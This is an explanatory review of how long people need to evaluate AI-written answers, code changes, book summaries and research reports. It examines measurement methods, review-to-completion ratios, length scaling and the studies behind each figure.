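# How long people need to evaluate long documents, code changes and agent runs

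## What counts as review time and how it is recorded

Review time is the time a person spends reading AI output, checking it and deciding whether to accept it. The output may be a paragraph, a research report, a code change or the record of several hours of work by an AI agent. Review time limits how much output people can oversee, and it tends to grow as the output gets longer and harder. Researchers and companies have measured it in several fields, but they have not all measured the same thing.

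Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI coding tool submits a 400-line change as a pull request, a proposed code change that someone must review before it enters the program. The request reaches a reviewer at ten on Monday morning. She reads it for 25 minutes on Tuesday and another 15 early on Wednesday, then approves it at ten that morning. Her employer, a contractor, bills the client for one hour. The review took 40 minutes of reading, two days from request to approval, and one hour of billed time.

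The 40 minutes are *active review time*, the minutes a person spends reading and checking an output, excluding waiting and breaks. The two days are *elapsed time*, the time from the request for review to the decision, including any waiting. The billed hour depends on both the work and the contract. A firm deciding how many reviewers to hire needs the active minutes, while a programmer who cannot continue until the change is approved cares about the two days.

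### Elapsed time

Software projects have plenty of data on elapsed time because review tools record the date of each step. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 350,000 reviews from open-source projects that use one of two review tools, Gerrit and Phabricator. The median time to acceptance was 42 hours on Gerrit and 16 on Phabricator. The median time to merging, when the change enters the shared code, was 49 hours on Gerrit and 52 on Phabricator. Which tool looks faster therefore depends on whether review time ends at acceptance or at merging. This is because Gerrit merges accepted changes automatically by default, whereas on Phabricator a person has to do it. The typical Phabricator change spent between 29% and 63% of its review lifetime waiting after acceptance, depending on the project.

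The mean can also mislead, because a few forgotten requests can sit for months and raise it. In LLVM, a compiler project, the mean time to acceptance was 255 hours and the median was 23 hours.

Such figures don't show reading time. As Kudrjavets and colleagues point out, a reviewer who responds late may still have done the review efficiently, and there is no record of what happened before the response. Some companies separate reading time from elapsed time. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), Meta logs reviewers' viewing time separately from time in review and total clock time.

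### Ways of recording active time

The easiest method is to ask the reviewer, though its accuracy seems to depend on when one asks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random, and reported the time they had spent on each task. On the tasks with screen recordings, AI made the work 24% slower according to the self-reports and 25% slower according to the length of the recordings. But when the same developers looked back on the whole study, they believed AI had made them 20% faster, while the measured effect over all tasks was a 19% slowdown. The close match between self-reports and recordings is in the percentage slowdown, which doesn't show that the reported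 minutes were accurate. If every developer had overstated every task by a quarter, with and without AI, the percentage would have been the same.

People find it harder to report their own time when they work with AI agents. In a follow-up study that began in August 2025, METR (2026) judged its time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Some said they often switched to an unrelated task while an agent worked. When someone reads one agent's output while two others are running, there is no obvious way to divide that time among the tasks.

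Tool logs don't depend on people's memory, but they record events, such as a click, a comment or a file opened, and an analyst needs a rule about gaps to turn these into minutes. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes the rule used at Google. It joins a person's events into one session if they fall on the same day, belong to the same task and are within ten minutes of each other. The session runs from the first event to the last. The rule therefore counts a nine-minute phone call between two clicks as reviewing and leaves out twelve minutes of reading without a click. To test the results, the team had 25 engineers keep a diary for a day. Agreement between the logs and the diaries, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.81 for reviewing time and 0.84 for time spent on email. Some of the mismatches occurred because people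 forgot to enter tasks in their diaries, and some came from multitasking or from tools without logs.

Measured review time depends a lot on which events are logged. When Google began to log each time the review tool gained or lost focus on the screen, measurable review activity rose by about two hours per engineer per week, presumably because the earlier logs had missed that time.

The same difficulty arises in measuring how long clinicians spend in electronic patient records. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, reviewed 102 studies that rely on such logs. The length of inactivity after which a study stopped counting time ranged from five seconds to five minutes. Seventeen articles argued that the measures may undercount use, for example when a clinician reads without clicking, and only eight reported any validation.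 The timestamps themselves are less doubtful than what the person was doing between them. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with an observer's notes for 101 clinic visits and found average differences of about a minute or less.

Screen recordings come closer to direct observation, but analysing them takes a lot of work. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds, which covered 29% of the hours their developers worked. This let them separate review from other work. On 44 tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. Screen recordings don't show whether anyone was paying attention to the screen, and they miss paper notes and conversations.

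People may also work differently when someone is watching. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) describes an experiment by Daniel and Woody in which students read a textbook chapter either under observation in a laboratory or at home, where they timed themselves. The laboratory group took 34 minutes and the home group 69, with no difference in comprehension. The experiment cannot show how much of the gap is due to distraction and how much to poor timekeeping. Either way, laboratory times may be a poor guide to the hours an employer will have to pay for.

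Vendor invoices are the least informative record. An invoice may round time up to the next quarter of an hour, include time spent reading instructions and on calls with the client, or, if the vendor charges per item, list no time. Reviewers paid by the hour have a reason to report more time, while those paid a fixed price have a reason to hurry, so the error may not always be in the same direction. There seem to be no public checks of invoices against logs or recordings, and without them the size of the error is unknown.

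### Completion time and the review ratio

*Completion time* is the time a skilled person needs to do a task without AI. The *review ratio* is active review time divided by completion time for the same task. If a programmer would have needed five hours to write the 400 lines in the example above, the ratio is 40 minutes divided by 300 minutes, or about 0.13. At a ratio of 1, the reviewer could have done the task herself in the time she spent checking it. The ratio can exceed 1. For example, an expert can write down a fact from memory in seconds, but a reviewer may need half an hour to trace it to a source.

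The ratio makes sense only if both times are active time. Dividing the two days of elapsed time by five hours of work would give 9.6, which would mostly reflect how busy the reviewer was. Ideally, a study times both activities on the same tasks, as OpenAI did for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work.

When nobody has done the task by hand, researchers sometimes estimate the completion time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of work with a coding agent, how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Compared with the time that seven METR staff members actually spent, these estimates implied time savings by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13. The researcher treats this factor as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain is substantially lower. Any error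 in such an estimate also affects a review ratio that uses it as the denominator. If the estimate is twice the true completion time, the ratio is half its true value.

### How time grows with length

A common formula for how review time grows with length is T = a × L^b, where T is review time, L is the length of the output, a is a constant that depends on the material and the reviewer, and b is the *length exponent*. If b is 1, twice the length takes twice the time. If b is above 1, long outputs take more time per line than short ones, and if it is below 1, they take less.

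Two observations are enough to calculate it. In an invented example, a reviewer spends 20 minutes on a change of 100 lines and 40 minutes on one of 400 lines. The time has doubled while the length has quadrupled, so

b = ln(40/20) / ln(400/100) = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5.

Her *review rate*, the amount of output she reviews per hour, has risen from 300 lines to 600. If b were 1, the longer change would have taken her 80 minutes.

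Two observations cannot confirm the formula, though. The same times fit a reviewer who needs about 13 minutes to understand the purpose of any change and then four seconds a line. For a change of 1,600 lines, the power formula predicts 80 minutes, while the fixed start-up time plus four seconds a line predicts 120. Only data on long outputs can distinguish the two, but long outputs often differ from short ones in difficulty as well as length.

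Even a well-measured exponent of 0.5 has two possible explanations, which would produce the same review times. The reviewer may learn the context once and recognise repeated patterns, so she needs less time per line to check the change equally well. Or she may skip more as the change gets longer.

Telling them apart requires the *detection yield*, the share of the defects present that a review finds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 100-line change contains 5 defects and the 400-line change 20, and that she finds 4 of the 5. If she also finds 16 of the 20, her yield stays at 80% and the gain in efficiency is real. If she finds only 8, her yield drops to 40%, and she saved time by checking less. Calculating the yield depends on knowing how many defects there were. Experimenters can plant a known number, but in ordinary work the total is rarely known.

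When an output has no countable list of faults, as with an essay or a strategy memo, reviews can be assessed by *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often independent reviewers of the same output reach the same judgment. If agreement holds steady while the time per page falls, it is more plausible that reviewers are working more efficiently. This is weaker evidence than how many faults reviewers find, because reviewers who all skim and all approve will agree perfectly.

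Kudrjavets and colleagues found that reviewers became less likely to accept a code change outright in their first response as changes grew larger, but that immediate acceptance became more common again from about 180 lines upwards. They suspect that engineers look at big changes only lightly. This is reasonable, but their data don't include reading time or the number of missed defects, and they leave it for future studies to verify. Jaspan and colleagues report that reviews of C++ code at Google took 4.5% less time once the code's author had earned an internal certificate in coding style, but they must assume equal quality before and after because the logs contain nothing to confirm it.

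### The minimum that reading speed sets

A review of prose can be checked without counting defects, because a reviewer who has read the whole text must have spent at least as long as reading it takes. Brysbaert combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. He had to assume that the texts in these studies were mainly non-fiction. The table gives the resulting reading times.

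| Length of text | At 300 words a minute | At 238 words a minute | At 175 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words (a short answer) | 1 min | 1 min 16 s | 1 min 43 s |
| 3,000 words (a report) | 10 min | 12 min 36 s | 17 min 9 s |
| 100,000 words (a book) | 5 h 33 min | 7 h | 9 h 31 min |

These are times for reading with ordinary comprehension. Brysbaert left out studies in which people proofread or studied a text for fact retrieval. Those tasks are closer to what a reviewer does, so checking should take longer. Hard texts also slow people down. In one experiment he cites, readers managed 262 words a minute on easy passages and 182 on difficult ones. At the lower speed, the 3,000-word report takes over 16 minutes to read, not counting time spent looking things up. The figures do not apply to program code, because people do not read it as continuous prose.

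The meta-analysis also found no evidence that reading speed differs between short and long tests. Reading time therefore has a length exponent of about 1, so review time can follow an exponent below 1 only up to some length if the reviewer reads the whole text. A reviewer who spends 10 minutes on a 300-word answer, and whose time grows with an exponent of 0.5, would spend 32 minutes on 3,000 words, which is more than reading requires. At about 19,000 words she would spend 79 minutes, which is just enough for an average reader to read the text once. She would spend about three hours on the 100,000-word book, which takes seven hours to read at an average speed, so she would leave more than half of it unread.

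## Judging answers of a few paragraphs

An average reader needs about half a minute to read a 120-word answer. Reviewers spend any further time on other work, such as recalling or looking up facts, comparing versions and choosing a rating. How much of this work they do depends on who they are and what the study requires.

### Rating whole answers or single sentences

In *LONGQAEVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six physicians to rate answers to 100 medical questions that patients had submitted to an online health service. Each question had three answers: one by a physician, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The physician-written answers averaged 106 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-4's 124 and Llama's 170. Three of the six physicians rated each answer. The researchers hired the raters through a freelance platform at $25 an hour, and the raters had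 between 3 and 15 years of experience with patients.

In the whole-answer design, a physician read the question and the answer, then rated the answer on a five-point scale for correctness, relevance to the question, and safety, meaning whether it explained the risks. In the sentence-level design, the screen highlighted one sentence and the physician rated it on the same criteria, taking the rest of the answer into account. The researchers drew six sentences at random from longer answers to limit the cost. Each physician used both designs in alternating blocks, so differences in speed between physicians do not explain the difference in time between the designs.

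The software measured the time from when an answer appeared until the physician moved on to the next. This is close to active review time, but it would include any break taken with the page open. The table shows the average times and inter-rater agreement. The ranges in the right-hand column come from two ways of combining the sentence ratings.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
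| Average time per answer | 239 s | 460 s |
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Agreement on safety | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The agreement measure is Randolph's κ, which equals (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where P is the share of rater pairs who give the same rating and k is the number of options. The researchers merged the scale's five points into three, so k is 3 and a κ of 0.74 means about 83% of rater pairs agreed.

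The answers averaged about 133 tokens, which take an average reader at most 34 seconds to read. Even in the faster design, the physicians spent about seven times that long on a whole answer. A physician who sees only one answer to a question might need longer still, because the physicians in this study received all three answers to a question in the same batch, and anything they looked up for the first also helped with the other two.

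Sentence-level rating required up to 18 ratings per answer instead of three but took less than twice as long, presumably because the physicians had to understand the question and recall the relevant medicine only once with either design.

The extra time improved agreement on correctness but not on relevance, probably because a physician can often check a factual claim by itself, while a sentence of background may look irrelevant until the physician reads what it leads to. Safety is hard to rate in both designs because the rater has to think of risks the answer should have mentioned. When the physicians re-rated six answers at the end of the study, they gave the same whole-answer safety rating only 47% of the time, though six answers are too few to rely on.

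High agreement on correctness doesn't prove that the physicians checked carefully. In the sentence-level design, average correctness scores were between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, so the physicians judged nearly everything correct. Randolph's κ doesn't correct for agreement that comes from approving nearly everything. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so we can't calculate a detection yield from the study.

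The rating method also affected the scores. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged them sentence by sentence. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length and elaboration for accuracy, which would have put the physicians' shorter answers at a disadvantage. A team of doctors had curated those answers, so the higher score is more plausible. If that score is right, the additional 220 seconds per answer, which cost about $1.50 in physician pay, removed a bias.

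### Rating a sample of sentences

Rating only some of the sentences takes less time. Bologna and colleagues drew random subsets from their existing ratings and found that the score from three sentences correlated at above 0.8 with the score from all six. Three-sentence ratings also varied less between physicians than whole-answer ratings did for correctness and safety, but slightly more for relevance. They conclude that rating three sentences is about as reliable as rating six and takes about half as long, which is roughly the time needed to rate the whole answer.

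The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the three sentences are half of the six. Even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated, the average of three would have a correlation of √(3/6), or about 0.71, with the average of all six. (The study uses a rank correlation, for which the value would be similar.) The comparison of variation between physicians is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

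The time saved is an estimate, because the study describes no condition in which physicians rated only three sentences from the start. Half of 460 seconds is 230, but a physician still has to read the question and the whole answer to judge three sentences in context. If that reading takes a minute, only the other 400 seconds are halved, and three sentences would take about 260 seconds. This is close to the 239 seconds for a whole answer, so the recommendation is reasonable for anyone who wants to compare the average quality of several AI systems.

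Sampling is much less suitable for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to send to a patient. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer gives a dangerous dose, a random sample of three sentences includes it 38% of the time, and a sample of six includes it 75% of the time. The rater might notice the error anyway while reading for context, but the study did not test this. Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that sentence-level rating may also miss errors that arise only from the combination of two sentences.

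### Crowd workers comparing pairs

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) timed both writing and judging in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a language model writes an answer from documents that a search engine has found. In the writing part of the study, 34 freelancers did this by hand. For each response, they received a topic and 20 passages and wrote about 250 words with citations, as a bulleted list, an essay or a news item. They wrote 903 responses, which took 10 minutes 22 seconds each on average (rounded up to about 11 minutes in the paper's overview). GPT-4o wrote another 903 from the same material.

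The researchers recruited 420 crowd workers to judge responses to 65 topics, with six responses per topic. A worker compared two responses to the same topic by answering seven questions, such as which was easier to follow, which covered more aspects of the topic and which was better overall.

The overview gives a time of about 0.6 minutes per judgment. A judgment must be one worker's answer to one question about one pair, because 1,352 pairs, five workers per pair and seven questions multiply to 47,320, the number of judgments in the paper.

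The figure of 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds, seems to be a mistake, because it is too long for one question and too short for a whole pair. A questionnaire had 15 pairs and took 25 minutes on average, so workers spent about 100 seconds on a pair and 14 seconds on each question. The pay also supports 14 seconds. At the reported wage of $13.20 an hour, 14 seconds of work costs 5 cents and 36 seconds costs 13 cents, while the overview puts the cost of a judgment at 6 cents.

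At 100 seconds a pair, the average worker had too little time to read both responses at a normal pace. Reading two 270-word responses takes an average reader 136 seconds and a fast reader, at 300 words a minute, 108 seconds, and the workers also had to answer seven questions. The researchers drew the pairs at random from 65 topics, so workers can't often have saved time by seeing the same response again. Some workers may have taken longer than average and read everything, but many must have skimmed.

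To filter out careless work, Gienapp and colleagues rejected questionnaires that took less than 10 minutes, or 20 seconds per text. They say a fast reader can get through 120 words in that time, which is half of an average response. A worker could therefore pass the filter after reading half of each text and spending no time on the questions.

Skimming may be enough for some of the questions, since a reader can see at a glance which of two responses is better organised or covers more points. Bulleted lists received higher grades than essays and news items, as one would expect if workers skimmed, though careful readers may like lists too. The researchers did not ask workers to check facts, because that requires a detailed comparison with the sources. For "topical correctness", workers judged only which response better answers the query.

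Agreement between workers was low, averaging 0.19 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.41 after the researchers removed roughly the least competent quarter of the workers, and to 0.48 after they also removed the fifth of pairs on which the workers had mostly failed to reach a majority. Gienapp and colleagues consider the resulting labels reliable and point out that earlier studies report similar values. However, some of the increase comes from the method itself. The software estimates competence largely from how well a worker's answers match those of the others, so removing the lowest-scoring workers raises agreement almost automatically, as does removing pairs on which workers disagreed.

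Three of the researchers judged 30 of the hardest pairs themselves and reached an α of only 0.03. Some pairs are probably too similar for anyone to rank, however long they look at them.

A single worker spent about 50 seconds per response, or 8% of the time it took to write one, but did not check the content. That figure also excludes the repeated judgments the method needs. Each response appeared in at least five pairs, and five workers judged each pair. Judging all 390 responses took about 188 hours, or 29 minutes per response, almost three times as long as writing one.

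### Experts who had to give reasons

Experts who had to justify their choice reported spending 15 to 30 minutes per question on the same kind of comparison in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023). The researchers hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose the better of two answers and explain why. If the experts found a factual error, they had to quote it, say why it was wrong and give a reference if they could. The answers averaged roughly 100 words each, so reading both takes less than a minute. Writing the explanation, which averaged 174 words, must account for several minutes of the reported time. The times are the experts' own estimates, and exact records weren't needed for payment because the experts earned a fixed $3.25 per question.

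Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowd workers who had judged answers from WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowd workers in 20. The crowd workers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which they could judge without knowing the subject. The comparison is rough because the two groups saw different questions, and the crowd workers' explanations were optional and much shorter. In the four fields with more than one expert, agreement between experts ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history (on Fleiss' κ, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to different views of what makes a good answer, which more time would not necessarily resolve.

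### What published evaluations disclose

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people had judged long AI-written texts. They looked for 20 details that other researchers would need to repeat each evaluation. The median paper gave seven, even though the team counted any information at all about a detail. Of the papers, 85% reported the number of texts judged, 77% the number of judges, 46% the agreement between judges and 29% information on pay.

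Mei and colleagues give no such figure for annotation time or text length, because neither was among the 37 questions they asked about each paper. The sample paragraph they recommend as a minimum standard of reporting doesn't include time per item either.

If a paper doesn't report the time per item but gives both the price per item and the hourly wage, dividing the price by the wage gives the time. For the crowd workers' questionnaires, $5.50 divided by $13.20 an hour does come to 25 minutes. The 29% is an upper limit on how often this is possible, since it includes papers that mention pay without giving both figures.

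### A cost per item, not a length exponent

The studies of physicians, crowd workers and experts each give an average time per item. None of them estimates how time grows with length, and combining them does not provide an estimate either.

| Study | Task for each item | Text to read | Average time | Time for an average reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna and colleagues, whole answer | 3 ratings by a physician | about 133 tokens | 3 min 59 s | 34 s at most |
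| Bologna and colleagues, by sentence | up to 18 ratings by a physician | about 133 tokens | 7 min 40 s | 34 s at most |
| Gienapp and colleagues | 7 choices by a crowd worker | about 540 words | 1 min 40 s | 2 min 16 s |
| Xu and colleagues | 1 choice and a written explanation by an expert | about 210 words | 15 to 30 min (self-reported) | 53 s |

Fitting T = a × L^b to the first and third rows, with tokens treated as words, gives an exponent of about −0.6, which would mean that longer texts take less time to judge. The difference in time comes from the reviewers and their instructions.

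The physicians' data could in principle better show how rating time grows with length, because the answers varied in length and the software timed each rating. Llama's answers were on average 60% longer than the physicians' own. Rating them would take 60% longer with an exponent of 1, and about 27% longer with an exponent of 0.5. But the published times are averages over all three sources. Even separate averages would mix the effect of length with those of style and quality, since each source wrote differently. The crowd workers' questionnaires are less useful, because the researchers gave each questionnaire a similar mix of long and short responses to even out the workload, and nearly all responses were close to 250 words.

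A better test would give the same reviewers texts of, say, 100, 400 and 1,600 words on comparable subjects, with a known number of errors in each, and record the time taken and the errors found. The instructions would have to stay the same, because they alone can determine the exponent. If the reviewer rates every sentence, time should grow at least in proportion to length, and faster if she has to reread other parts of the text for each sentence. If she rates three sentences regardless of length, only the reading time grows and the exponent falls well below 1. She would then rate 38% of an eight-sentence answer but only 4% of an 80-sentence report.

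## Judging book summaries and research reports

An average reader takes about two minutes to read a one-page summary of a novel and seven hours to read the novel itself, at 100,000 words. Even if the summary is well written, a reviewer who doesn't know the book can't tell whether it describes the plot correctly or leaves out a major event. Review time therefore depends on the length of the source as well as the length of the output, and the source may be 200 times as long.

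### Splitting a book into passages

OpenAI ran into this problem when it tried to train versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels from human feedback. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) report in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that their labellers, who were paid to write and judge summaries, took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary. Reading 100,000 words at average speed would take less time, but some of the books may have been longer, and people who have to write a summary afterwards presumably read more carefully.

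To spare labellers from reading whole books, the researchers split the task. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text, which the model summarised in turn. After about three such rounds, one summary of the whole book remained. At each step, a labeller read one passage or one set of joined summaries, then either wrote a summary of it or chose the better of two written by the model. She judged summaries only against that short text, checking whether they covered the important points, were accurate and made sense.

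| Task | Reading | Writing or judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a whole book | over 12 h | over 1 h | over 13 h |
| Summarise one passage | 2.5 min | 4 min | 6.5 min |
| Compare two summaries of one passage | 2.5 min | 1.5 min | 4 min |

The reading time for a passage is plausible, because an average reader would need only two and a half minutes for 600 tokens even if every token were a full word. The labellers therefore had time to read everything they were judging. They usually made three comparisons per passage, so the reading time was spread over all three, which brought the time down to 1.8 minutes per comparison.

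These times give a rough ratio of review time to writing time. Comparing two summaries of a passage took 62% of the time it took to write one, or 28% per comparison when there were three comparisons per passage. Wu and colleagues do not separately time the judging of a whole-book summary. But a reviewer who has not read the book needs the same 12 hours to read it as the writer does, so the ratio for a whole book is at least about 90%.

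Splitting a book into passages doesn't reduce the work of checking the whole book. At 4 minutes each, 200 passages take more than 13 hours, not counting the later rounds. OpenAI saved time because it needed feedback to train a model, and a sample of passages was enough for that. A model trained only on steps from the openings of books did about as well on whole books as one trained on steps from all parts. Someone checking whether a particular summary is right can't rely on a sample, though she can divide the passages among several people.

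### Errors that are invisible in a passage

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear he is asking her to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller who saw only the same passage would have had no reason to mark this as wrong.

Wu and colleagues describe other errors of this kind. In a mystery, an early detail may become important only at the end, and a passage summary that leaves it out looks fine. Love or resentment may build up through many moments that are each too minor to include in a passage summary, so a main theme of the book disappears without anyone making a visible mistake. In the later rounds, labellers compared each summary with the summaries below it, not with the book. If a passage summary confused two characters, a faithful summary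 of it would repeat the confusion and still deserve a good rating.

The researchers could see the effect because they also had people read whole books. They chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training, and assigned two labellers to each. Both labellers read the book, wrote a summary, and then rated the models' summaries and the other labeller's from 1 to 7. The two labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summaries were better. Ratings of whole-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings of any individual step. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6. The most frequent and serious complaint was that the model confused characters and their actions. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

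Labellers might have caught some of these errors if they had been allowed to look up the original text when a joined summary was confusing or contradictory. Wu and colleagues considered allowing this but decided against it, partly because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time and partly because it would have made the labellers' task harder. Newer models don't have that limit, but a labeller who goes back to the book loses some of the time saved by splitting it.

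### Checking every claim in a summary

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided the reading time by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. They recruited 14 freelancers and bought electronic copies of 26 recent books from the freelancers' reading lists. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, or about 91,000 words at the usual rough rate of three words per four tokens. Five language models from early 2024 summarised each book in about 600 tokens, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 short claims, about 24 per summary.

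Each annotator checked all five summaries of a book. She labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, explained her choice where necessary and quoted evidence from the book, which she could search by keyword. She also wrote a general comment on each summary.

The work took about 11 hours and paid $200 per book, or 2 hours 12 minutes and $40 per summary, with an average of about 5.4 minutes per claim. Each summary was roughly 450 words long, so the work took nearly five hours per 1,000 words. The standard deviation was 6.3 hours per book, so the average is a poor guide to how long any one person will take.

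The annotators probably spent much of the 5.4 minutes on documentation. They supplied evidence for nearly every claim, and this evidence averaged 195 tokens, ten times the length of the claim. One annotator said she could tell immediately whether a claim about the book's themes was true, but had trouble finding a quotation that proved it. A reviewer who only has to give a verdict might be much faster.

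How much of the book a reviewer must know depends on the claim. Some false claims are easy to refute. For example, one summary described a couple as having a brief affair, while the book states that they are married. Of the 205 unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues classified, 37% contradicted the text directly in this way, and 50% required indirect reasoning from what the book says. An invented event is harder to refute with a quotation. One summary of the novel *Yellowface* had a mother confront the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, and to reject this, the annotator had to know that the book contains no such scene. Claims about themes, style or structure, such as that the story is told out of order, also depend on the book as a whole, and one annotator remarked that for such claims "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

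The checking seems to have been good, though the evidence is limited. For two of the books, the researchers found a second annotator who had read them. The two annotators gave the same label to 91% of 115 claims, with a Cohen's κ of 0.62. Unlike the measure used in the study of physicians' ratings, Cohen's κ corrects for agreement that arises because most claims are true. Nobody planted errors, so the detection yield is unknown.

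A reviewer who only checks claims one by one will also miss what a summary leaves out, just as a labeller who sees only one passage misses a theme that runs through the book. Annotators marked 91% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate of the five models, as faithful. But in their general comments, they complained of omissions in 52% of its summaries and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

### When the reviewer has not read the book

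The 11 hours leave out the time the annotators had already spent reading. A simple formula for a reviewer who starts from nothing is

T = (S + L) / r + n × c,

where S is the number of words in the source, L the number of words in the output, r the reading speed, n the number of claims and c the time per claim. For an average book and summary in this study, reading at 238 words a minute takes 6.4 hours and checking 24 claims takes 2.2, which makes 8.6 hours for one page of text. If the same person checks all five summaries, the reading is spread over them and the time falls to about 3.5 hours each.

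The time needed to read the book doesn't depend on the summary's length, which also lowers the length exponent. If the summary of the same book were twice as long and made twice as many claims, the review would take 10.8 hours instead of 8.6. That gives an exponent of 0.33, even if the reviewer checks every claim just as carefully.

### Checking half of a summary

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether annotators could check only part of a summary. It also surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the summaries. Twenty papers explicitly described human evaluation as time-consuming, difficult or expensive.

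One study used 120 summaries of around 200 words, some of science-fiction stories and some of biomedical articles. Three annotators judged each clause of each summary. Compared with rating whole summaries, this reduced the standard deviation between annotators from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100 for the stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. Different people did the two kinds of rating, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between physicians' whole-answer and sentence-level ratings.

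The researchers then calculated what the scores would have been if each annotator had judged only a random half of the clauses. The resulting ranking of summaries was close to the one based on all the clauses, with a Kendall's τ between 0.78 and 0.89 (1 means an identical order). Disagreement between annotators, measured by the standard deviation, rose by 30 to 40%.

This is a good result for comparing AI systems, though some of the agreement is automatic because the partial ratings are included in the full ones, as in the comparison of physicians' ratings of three sentences with their ratings of all six. Each annotator also received a different random half, so the three together covered about 88% of the clauses, while a single reviewer would cover only 50%.

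Krishna and colleagues warn that partial checking may not work well for summaries with very few errors, though they note that the systems of the time made many. That had begun to change a year later, when annotators in the book study marked only 2% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as unfaithful, or about one claim in every two summaries.

The study also found that reviewers check faster as they learn the source. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered 50 clauses in human-written story summaries, by swapping a name or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators classified 93% of the clauses correctly. The median time was 41 seconds per clause overall but 116 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary. When the researchers highlighted the story sentences they had matched to each clause by hand, the median for the first five fell to 60 seconds, while the overall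 median hardly changed. Annotators apparently spent the extra time at the start learning where things were in the story.

Multiplying the median of 41 seconds by the number of clauses would still underestimate the time needed to judge a whole summary. An average reader needs 22 minutes for a story of 5,200 words, and most of the annotators the researchers questioned said they had to read the entire source. If an annotator does all this reading before answering the first question, only one clause has a long time, and the median barely changes.

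### Research reports with many sources

AI research agents search the web, read what they find and write a report with citations. Such a report is harder to judge than a book summary in one respect, because its sources are dozens of separate documents rather than one book that somebody may already have read.

Many evaluations ask experts for an overall impression and don't require them to check the sources. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten PhD-level annotators took part in rating 72 reports on 12 topics. The same three people read all six reports on a topic and scored each from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. Reading six reports on the same topic makes it easier to notice what one of them lacks.

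Annotators for *ReportLogic* (2026), who had at least a master's degree, compared two reports at a time on several aspects of their logic and earned about $28 per comparison. If we assume they earned the $15 to $20 an hour that Krishna and colleagues paid, each comparison would have taken 84 to 112 minutes, or 42 to 56 minutes per report. That is enough time to read a 5,000-word report twice. Their qualifications make a higher wage quite possible, in which case the time would be shorter.

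Checking the citations is a separate task, and its size depends on what counts as one check. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) uses a language model to check each claim separately against each source cited for it, so a claim with three sources requires three checks. A person using this method would make the same number of checks.

As with books, researchers can reduce the work by giving the reviewer a shorter text to check against. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instructs annotators to check whether a sentence in a report agrees with the agent's own intermediate notes, such as a one-page research note, and with its list of verified web addresses. This shows whether an error arose in the final writing. However, if the note misrepresents a paper, a sentence that repeats the mistake counts as correct. OpenAI's joined summaries had the same weakness.

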